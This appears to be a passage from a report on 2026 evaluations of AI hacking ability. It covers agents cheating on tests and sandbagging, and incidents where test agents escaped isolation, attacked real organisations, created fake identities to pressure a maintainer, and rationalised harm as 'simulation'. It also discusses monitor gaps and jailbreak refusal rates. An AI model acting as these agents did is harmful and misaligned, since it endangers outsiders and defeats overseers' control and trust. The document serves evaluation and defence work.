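More capable models did not cheat more often in this study, though five models are too few to rule out a trend. AISI infers that training affects how often models cheat more than raw ability does, which is plausible. It also argues that cheating could become more serious even at a constant rate, because a stronger model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect or do more damage. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

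### Recognising a test and holding back

Most artificial tests are easy to recognise because the company is fictional, no employees are at work and a file contains a flag. METR observed Sol reasoning about the test environment, and agents can also learn about the people running it. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. According to a summary on AISI's *Blog*, the agent identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

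A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Its score would then be too low, and allowing more tokens or attempts wouldn't necessarily correct it, since the model could hold back every time. Deliberate failure is also hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. Sol, for example, did worse on FrontierCyber tasks rated easy than on those rated hard, which might look suspicious but is more likely explained by misjudged difficulty ratings.

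In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game", in which researchers compared ten methods of picking out models that were hiding their ability. This is a sensible way to test the methods because somebody knows which models those are, but it can't show how often frontier models underperform when nobody has trained them to.

None of the findings here shows a frontier model deliberately failing a cyber test. The known problems of 2026 mostly came from agents trying too hard to pass. This is somewhat reassuring about capability scores, since a model that will cheat to pass is probably not trying to fail. METR also took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have improved or they may have learned to avoid detection, and it doesn't think a conventional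 pre-release test can distinguish the two.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It did 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. The machines were isolated from AISI's other systems but had open access to the internet. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines, and within an hour it had stopped every run.

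AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

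AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. This can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

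Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This also makes the capability results less reliable, since an agent that uses another's work has a head start. Testers who calculate confidence intervals as if the runs were independent will get intervals that are too narrow.

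AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that nobody could buy these models in the form it tested. Both points limit what the incident shows about ordinary use of the models, but other testers were working under much the same conditions.

### Breaches at the developers

OpenAI had a worse incident the same month, when its agents broke out of a supposedly isolated environment during an internal cyber evaluation and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that the agents were apparently looking for information that would help them solve the test or get round it. If so, they were both cheating and attacking an outsider. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by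 the agents, and the campaign also involved four accounts on other companies' services.

Anthropic's incidents had a duller cause. An outside firm had built capture-the-flag tasks in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July and later found a fourth:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
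- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular has traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault in one test scenario. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents.

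When several developers use the same evaluator, one mistake by that evaluator can affect them all. If the mistake gives an agent internet access when testers believe it is offline, the agent may look things up, which can make its scores unreliable. SC Media suggests that customers ask whether an evaluator could tell them, months later, which of their runs had used a faulty configuration.

Even the developers have trouble answering that question. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of runs, but missed a group that also had internet access and included the fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. There is little alternative to using a model for a search of that size, but this meant a Claude model was checking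 the conduct of other Claude models. AISI had far less to search, and had scanned about 40,000 of its past records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Did the models take the targets for simulations?

Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. It retracted this explanation in September. It now thinks that it relied too much on the beliefs stated in Claude's reasoning, and that the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue.

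In replays, researchers restarted a model from a point in the original record and changed what it saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to judge that the computer output came from a real system when they saw it without the preceding history. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it probably would not have been enough for Mythos 5.

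In its October follow-up, AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When asked, it often agreed that the attack would do harm. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the same incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays started from a chosen point in a run that had already gone wrong, so the results are good evidence that Mythos 5 differs from the other three models but don't show how often it would attack from a fresh start.

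Replays are also always simulations, because researchers can't let a model attack the real maintainer again. A model that dismisses a replay as a simulation is therefore right, and running more replays won't change that. Anthropic tested newer models on a copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may have been reasoning correctly or making the same excuse as Mythos 5, and Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

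A capability test can work better if the model treats everything in it as simulated, because the model then has no reason to hold back. However, this also makes the model more dangerous if the test environment's isolation fails.

### What testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Anthropic stopped outside testing of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own, then resumed on 31 August. OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning.

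AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations after working with the NCSC on three changes. Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas the cyber ranges previously had it by default. Purpose-built monitoring now tracks runs in real time and can flag or block actions. In July, AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which detected the traffic only afterwards. AISI also redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and it now checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

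Anthropic imposed similar rules on outside firms that test its models with reduced safeguards. The firms must work without internet access by default, check the isolation before each round of tests and watch the runs throughout. They must also give the model its limits as instructions. KultureGeek's *Anthropic reprend les tests cyber externes de Claude avec de nouveaux garde-fous* explains that an instruction not to use the internet still applies if the isolation fails. If the model has instead been told that there is no internet access, that statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat every website it can reach as part of the exercise.

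American agencies followed on 16 October with ten voluntary practices, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise testers to let agents reach only addresses on an approved list, through a monitored gateway, and to confirm that the monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting any agent after an incident.

The number of runs shows why testers need several layers of protection. Suppose an agent with internet access goes out of bounds in only 1% of runs. Over 355 runs, the size of AISI's capture-the-flag suite with five attempts at each task, the chance of at least one incident is:

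1 − 0.99³⁵⁵ = 0.97, or 97%.

If live monitoring stops 95% of those attempts, the rate of completed ones falls to 0.05% per run, and the chance of at least one incident falls to about 16%. Reliable isolation would reduce it further. These figures assume that runs are independent and that the monitor misses attempts at random, but a real monitor is more likely to keep missing the same kind of attempt. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it ran that test itself, on cases it already knew about. A different type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

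Live monitoring also affects the score. Anthropic's system ends a run when a model starts to "aggressively probe or escape a testing environment", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Aggressive probing is a large part of a hacking test, so some stopped runs may be false alarms. Testers then face METR's choice again, because a stopped run might have succeeded. They should at least publish the number of stopped runs separately.

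### What isolation costs

Attackers can use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up an exploit published that morning, so a test without internet access may underestimate the model. But access can also inflate the score, because the agent may copy a solution that somebody has posted online. That is realistic for a published flaw, which an attacker would also look up, but it doesn't show whether the model can find new ones.

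| Access | Likely effect on the score | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | Too low where the task needs outside tools or recent information | Low, unless the agent breaks out |
| Local copies of tools and documents | Too low if the testers forgot something useful | Low, unless the agent breaks out |
| Approved sites through a monitored gateway | Closer to an attacker's conditions | Depends on what the agent can do on those sites |
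| Open internet | Closest to an attacker's conditions, but too high if the agent can copy answers | High |

Local copies of tools recover much of what the agent loses when its internet access is restricted, since AISI had provided that access mainly for downloading tools. The list of approved sites needs care, because most testers would include GitHub as a source of tools, and the Mythos 5 agent approached the maintainer there. A list that let the agent download from a site but not post there would have been much safer.

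Isolating agents from the internet can also fail. It would have prevented the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, where agents had internet access, but OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

Diario TI reports a proposal to test agents in stages, starting with simulated networks and copies of services and moving on to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Testers would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a person approving the risky actions. This is sensible, and it would also let testers estimate how much isolation lowers a model's success rate, by running the same tasks with and without access to the authorised destinations. If a model solved 40% of them offline and 46% with that access, testers would have a rough correction for similar tasks. It might not hold for the hardest ones, where a newly published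 exploit could decide the result.

Deception is hard to test, whatever network access the agent has. Attackers constantly trick people, and Mythos 5 tried to do so without being prompted. A range with no people in it doesn't measure this ability, but testers can't try deception on people who haven't agreed to take part. They can use volunteers, who know that something is coming, or models playing employees, which may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

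The new rule that every task must be solvable also conflicts with some of the most informative tests, such as Zero Energy, which Help Net Security notes had no planted attack path, and searches for unknown flaws in real software. These tasks may look impossible to an agent, and AISI suspects that seemingly impossible tasks are the ones that lead agents to go out of bounds. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, and testers would be wise to do the same with any task that nobody has solved, even though this may make the scores somewhat too low.

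## Turning test results into release decisions

Running Zero Energy offline made little difference to how people interpreted the Astra models' results, since both models succeeded anyway. A test that may underestimate a model is a bigger problem when the model fails, because the developer then has to decide whether the failure justifies releasing the model.

One verified success shows that a model has an ability, at least against that target. A failure may be due to poor elicitation or a faulty task rather than a lack of ability, so the developer has to judge how much reassurance it offers.

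### What a failed test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 40% chance its new model can break into a certain kind of network. The test detects this ability in 90% of the models that have it and never gives a false positive. Real testers can only approach a false-positive rate of zero, by checking each success for cheating. Out of 1,000 such models, 400 would have the ability and 360 of those would pass. The other 40 would fail, along with the 600 that lack the ability. So after a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is 40 in 640, or about 6%.

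A test that detects the ability less often leaves much more doubt:

| Chance that the test detects the ability | Chance of the ability after a failure, starting from 40% | Chance of the ability after a failure, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 19% |
| 60% | 21% | 48% |
| 30% | 32% | 62% |

At 30% detection, the developer has paid for a test that moved its estimate only from 40% to 32%.

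More capable models are harder to clear for two reasons. The developer has more reason to suspect the ability before testing, so the model starts further to the right in the table. Detection also tends to get worse, because the abilities still in question need longer runs, larger budgets and targets with no known solution. If a model has a 40% chance of having the ability before testing and fails a test that detects 90% of able models, the chance falls to 6%. If its successor starts at 70% and the test detects only 60% of able models, a failure still leaves a 48% chance that it has the ability.

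A second test helps if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. If there is a 40% chance that a model has a capability, and each test would detect that capability 60% of the time, then failing one test lowers the chance to 21%, and failing a second, independent test lowers it to about 10%. But if both tests use the same poor scaffold, the second may miss everything the first missed, which would leave the chance at 21%.

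The weak point of this arithmetic is the detection rate, which nobody knows for a real test. Testers can estimate it by running the test on models they know have the ability, but no such model exists for an ability that AI hasn't shown before.

In November 2024, AISI published a template that developers could use to argue that a system lacked offensive cyber capabilities. Such "inability" arguments form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Arguing inability was reasonable when the best models struggled with beginners' exercises, but it was much riskier by March 2026. That month, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the NCSC reported that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company, though the best had got through more than half of one. The report was accurate, but it did not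 describe a lasting limit. Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of this kind, The Last Ones.

Successful attacks may not settle the release decision either. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so a developer whose model has broken into two still has to judge whether it could break into many. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether it represents a material change. This is easier than measuring risk directly, but the result depends heavily on the choice of reference model.

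### How sure a developer needs to be

A developer can be right to restrict access to a model even if the model is probably safe. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without restrictions would do 100 units of harm, and restricting any model would do 10 units, mostly because defenders and other honest users would lose a useful tool. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm from unrestricted release is 100*p*, so restriction is the better choice whenever *p* is above 10%.

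On these invented figures, the developer should release a model that fails the 90% test, since the chance that it has the capability is then 6%, and restrict one that fails the 60% test, where the chance is 21%. If the loss from restricting access were 30 units instead of 10, the cut-off would rise to 30%, and the developer should release both models. People who agree about the test result can therefore disagree about the release because they value defenders' access differently.

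The example also assumes that restriction prevents all the harm. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, restriction prevents less of it and the cut-off rises.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had not yet concluded that the model could do what the threshold describes. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Another cause of the delay was a two-week pause in some training after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in that incident. It restarted its large training run on 28 August.

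On 1 September, OpenAI ruled that Astra was Critical, the first of its models at that level. It cited benchmarks and expert-led tests, and said that the evidence taken together had led to its conclusion. Outsiders could check some of it much more easily than the rest:

| Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Perfect score on ExploitBench | Anyone with enough access to the model, since the benchmark is public |
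| Results on 20 recent V8 flaws | Outsiders could build a similar test, but OpenAI made this one for internal use |
| Two unknown V8 flaws that Astra found during that test | The software's maintainers |
| Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | OpenAI's experts, and the maintainers once they had the reports |

"Enough access" is an important condition. OpenAI says the results it shows reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, not the default product. An ordinary customer who got a lower score couldn't tell whether the safeguards had reduced it or OpenAI had exaggerated its results.

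The ruling obliged OpenAI to add protections, which is some reason to believe the company when it calls its own product dangerous. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers, which need enormous investment, mix their product launches with alarming announcements about cyber security. Describing a capability as frightening also makes the product look impressive. The case for the ruling is stronger now than in September because, according to CursDeGuvernare, the Zero Energy results support it.

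A "not Critical" rating from OpenAI would have been harder for outsiders to check. A sceptic can challenge a "Critical" rating by asking to see the exploits, but an evaluator can confirm "not Critical" only by showing that its own tests would have found the ability if the model had it. That requires knowing how often the tests detect the ability, and this rate is unknown.

### What the ruling changed

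OpenAI released Astra despite the ruling because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. However, it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI also restricted the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) reports that the public version has stricter protection than the one AISI tested, and that people who want to use it for cyber security must go through separate vetting.

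Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, the decision to release it depends on its safeguards, and the evidence about those is just as lopsided. One working bypass proves that a safeguard can fail, but testers who find none may just have lacked the skill.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would get at least one answer from Astra 36% of the time, compared with 93% for Sol. The improvement is large but wouldn't be adequate alone. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect abuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so the attacker's real chance should be lower, though the refusal rate doesn't show by how much.

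OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might do harm even without a malicious user. It built a "honeypot" test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, in which the model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

Four weeks later, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. AISI found that Astra carried out these attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests set up different situations, so both results may be correct, but Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test didn't rule out misbehaviour in another.

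### Kimi K3 and the release nobody can reverse

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a mistake by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department required it to get licences before providing its most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

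No company can withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copies. Before release, testers therefore have to anticipate everything users might later do to it, including building better scaffolds and training it further.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, comparing the model with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field, and with leading American models. NIST reports graded scores on ExploitBench of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Neither model produced a full exploit, as The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

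| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the model's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with seven for the best closed model. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. If the model's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts would produce no completions about 35% of the time, and five attempts 59% of the time. The agencies would then have reported only that Kimi K3 got about halfway.

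The absence of full exploits is only mildly reassuring. Even if the tasks were a random sample of real flaws, 41 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the agencies ran only a selection of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to run the tests it had used on other open-weight models on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, which was too late for the results to affect the release. Moonshot did release the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but the licence is unlikely to deter a criminal running a private copy.

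Kimi K3 is better compared with the models attackers could already download than with the best American models. It looks weak next to the American models, but the agencies tested those with their safeguards off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For an ordinary attacker, a weaker model that cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which was already available to download, on both tests, so its release probably gave attackers something new, although the agencies didn't measure how much extra harm it would enable.

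### How the NCSC read the Zero Energy result

The NCSC has to tell British organisations what to do about AI models, but it doesn't decide which ones go on sale. It published its interpretation of Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day that AISI published its results.

Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, declined to treat the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as writing that the result provided no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". The range had no such team, so the result doesn't show that one would win either. According to Diario TI, Haigh thought defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection would help only if they reacted in time. An attack that began at six in the evening and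 took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, when a security team that works office hours would just be starting on the night's alerts.

He was willing to infer more about ordinary companies, and thought the newest models could perhaps already break into some of them. Help Net Security reports that he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to patch vulnerabilities within hours, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until they do, they should assume somebody may already have broken into those systems.

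Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The same measures work against human attackers, so they are easier to justify on uncertain evidence. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were fast, persistent and cheap. An organisation that patches quickly benefits even if Zero Energy exaggerated what Astra can do. Patching takes staff time, and a rushed update can break a service, but an organisation doesn't need to wait for better evidence about any particular model before doing it.

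Haigh's forecast that open models will match Astra during 2027 relies on AISI's estimate of how far they trail the frontier. He put the lag at four to six months, while AISI's summary of its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gives four to seven. Seven months from Astra's release in September 2026 would be April 2027. The lag could lengthen, and two models are a thin basis for a forecast. But RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argued in a commentary after Claude Mythos appeared that a whole class of capability was likely to spread, so containing one model would not be enough.

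If they are right, restricting Astra mainly delays attackers' access to this level of ability, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

### What defenders lose

Defenders can do a lot with these models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on uses of AI that include strengthening systems and improving threat detection. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, Chichester of the NCSC says that government teams are finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents, so an open release can help a victim as well as an attacker.

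Restrictions have already disrupted legitimate users. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. OpenAI's controls on Astra are much milder, but the company expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long agent tasks unrelated to hacking.

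Supporters of wide access can argue that attackers will have similar tools within months, so defenders should get them first. This argument is most convincing when a model can fix software flaws as well as find them. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them, and the low share of Anthropic's reported flaws with known fixes also suggests this. Giving more people a tool that only finds flaws would do little to reduce that backlog.

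OpenAI's compromise is to give vetted defenders more access than the public. The choice of defenders matters, because a bank will probably find it easier to pass the vetting than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. But OpenAI can begin with a short list and lengthen it, so an overcautious start delays defenders by some months. Moonshot could not widen access gradually with Kimi K3 because it was publishing the weights. A developer that plans to do the same should therefore want much stronger evidence that a dangerous ability is absent, but tests are worst at providing that kind of evidence.

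OpenAI's announcement of the ruling gives the rate at which Astra refuses jailbreaks, but not the rate at which its safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Without the second figure, outsiders can't judge whether the loss from restriction is closer to the 10 units in the earlier example or to the 30.

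## Why skilled evaluators are scarce and what else limits outside testing

Outsiders could measure how often Astra's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, and check many of OpenAI's other claims about the model, if enough of them had the skills and access. Some evaluators say they can't find staff. Others say developers give them too little time with each model, a problem that more staff wouldn't solve.

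### The skills an evaluation needs

Starting a test takes almost no effort. In late 2024 Newton Cheng, who ran cyber testing for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, clicked a button and launched a thousand copies of an AI program, each with instructions to break into a computer or website and steal data. Within minutes the AI reported that the hack had worked, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. Somebody then has to find out whether it did work, by what route, and what that implies about a real target. This takes skills from several professions:

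| Skill | A task that needs it | A mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit research | Deciding whether a crash is a vulnerability, and whether an exploit would work on the official product | Counting ordinary crashes as discoveries |
| Network operations | Building a range and checking that its defences work | Letting agents skip a stage by accident |
| Machine-learning engineering | Building the scaffold and keeping long runs going | Blaming the model for a fault in the software around it |
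| Experiment design | Choosing the number of runs, the budget and the comparison group | Treating five failures as proof of safety |
| Security clearance | Testing in classified settings | Writing threat models without secret intelligence about attackers |

Even expert teams make these mistakes, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy shows.

In its advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for an engineer who can connect models to its scaffolds, debug unfamiliar systems from their logs and spot bugs in the records of runs. The engineer must also manage several evaluations at once and deal with developers and regulators. Reading the records of a hacking test also requires knowledge of hacking, because a run that looks like a string of errors to a software engineer may contain most of a working exploit.

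A team can divide the skills among its members, but someone has to understand both sides of each division. An exploit researcher who is new to language models may not realise that an agent failed because its scaffold left a password out of a summary, and a machine-learning engineer may not notice that a browser's sandbox is off. People who can do both jobs are bound to be much rarer than people who can do either. Suppose a country has 2,000 people who can write exploits for hardened software, one in 20 of them has also run experiments on AI agents, and half of those could get a security clearance. That leaves 50 people for all the country's developers, government institutes and contractors to share. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would shrink similarly.

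### How good the evidence of a shortage is

METR is the best-documented case of the shortage. In the summer of 2026 its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that a lack of talent held METR back more than a lack of money, and that she would ideally make the team many times larger. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, gives METR's staff as 35 and its highest advertised salary as $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said that the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, and that he would be glad to see the field grow tenfold.

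Money had been a more pressing concern a year earlier. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still asking donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026 it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to Business Standard. CNBC (2026) reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. At the highest advertised salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year. METR has other costs, and donors may spread their payments over several years, but it can clearly afford more than 35 people.

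METR has also raised its pay. The 2024 figures come from two METR adverts, and the later research salary comes from a copy of its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert.

| Type of post | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $158,000–365,000 | $250,000–450,000 |
| Engineering | $180,000–420,000 | $286,000–503,000 |

The bottom of each pay range rose by nearly 60% and the top by 20% or a little more. The jobs are not identical, and an organisation with more money can pay more even if candidates aren't scarce. But METR would have had less reason to raise pay if it could easily fill its posts at the old rates.

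METR's difficulty hiring is partly due to its own requirements. It wants "the best people in the world doing this work", and it expects technical staff to be in its office in Berkeley, California, three to five days a week. It would have more candidates if it accepted less experienced people or let staff work elsewhere. Its advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026) appeared on 10 March and was still up on 12 June, but that is weak evidence that the role is hard to fill, because METR has accepted applications on a rolling basis and may have hired several people in that time.

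METR's experience is weaker evidence about cyber specialists. The organisation focuses on the automation of AI research and on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. In its 2026 advert for an evaluation post, METR doesn't ask for cybersecurity, which it listed only as a "bonus" in 2024. METR's trouble recruiting suggests that good evaluators of any kind are hard to hire. People who can also attack hardened software are presumably harder to find, but nobody has measured by how much.

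Some evaluation firms have grown quickly. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. This doesn't contradict Barnes, because the firm's work differs enough from exploit research, but it shows that the scarcity is less severe in some areas.

Evidence about governments comes mostly from interviews. For *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on finding experts for an AI emergency, the American research institute LawAI spoke to people in government, industry, universities and non-profits. It concluded that the federal teams with relevant skills, including CAISI's, were typically small and overextended, while the leading AI companies employed hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. These findings cover only the United States and a much wider group than cyber red-teamers, since model evaluation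 and red-teaming make up just one of the eight categories of expertise LawAI considers necessary. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers in passing to "CAISI's $10 million". If that is a year's budget, it would pay about 20 people at METR's top rate, with nothing left for computing.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do this work. General surveys of the security workforce don't separate it from jobs such as monitoring a company's network, and no public source combines the vacancies and salaries at UK AISI, CAISI, the developers and their contractors. The case for a shortage depends on what a few employers and interviewees say, and employers have an interest in attracting applicants and donors. The case is still fairly strong, because METR has kept looking for people after increasing both its funding and its pay.

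### Where the people go

Anyone who can do this work has other well-paid options. Chris Painter, METR's president, says the organisation's salaries are close to those at AI companies but it can't offer shares. Anthropic has recently gone public, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so its employees' shares now have a market price. Security firms want the same people for ordinary client work, and independent exploit researchers can sell zero-days, which one evaluator estimates are worth $50,000 to $100,000 each.

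Governments find it even harder to compete. LawAI thinks that paying hundreds of specialists private-sector salaries would be too expensive for federal budgets and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. Hiring is also slow, usually taking three to six months even through the government's faster routes. A Secret-level clearance typically adds several months, and the highest clearances can take from six months to over a year.

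If an agency approached a candidate in July 2026 and began the process for the highest clearance only after hiring them, the candidate could start classified work between April 2027 and January 2028. By comparison, OpenAI took about four months to go from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. People without a clearance can still run unclassified tests, so the delay matters most for threat models that use secret intelligence and for testing in classified settings.

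Clearance rules also exclude some people altogether. Only US citizens can get the clearances that much of this work requires, and a large share of America's AI experts are not citizens. Past drug use can disqualify others or put them off applying. Staff at AI companies often own shares or options, which can create a conflict of interest under federal rules, and few will sell them for a job lasting a few months. The government shouldn't let people judge a product they would profit from, but these rules exclude many of those with the most recent experience.

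There is no well-established way to train for the work. METR's *Careers* describes selecting people through coding tests, take-home exercises and, in many cases, a trial of about two days in its office. Many technology companies recruit this way, but METR probably also has no qualification to rely on instead. LawAI adds that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge specialists quickly, so the lack of a qualification is a bigger problem for them than for METR.

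Practice is also hard to get. A newcomer can learn on public benchmarks and open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months. But only GPT-6 Astra's developer and the evaluators it chooses can run the model with its safeguards off. The experience employers most want is therefore available mainly to people who already do this work.

An evaluator with privileged access must protect that access, which takes additional skilled staff. METR's *Updates* describes two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later methodically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

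### What more staff wouldn't fix

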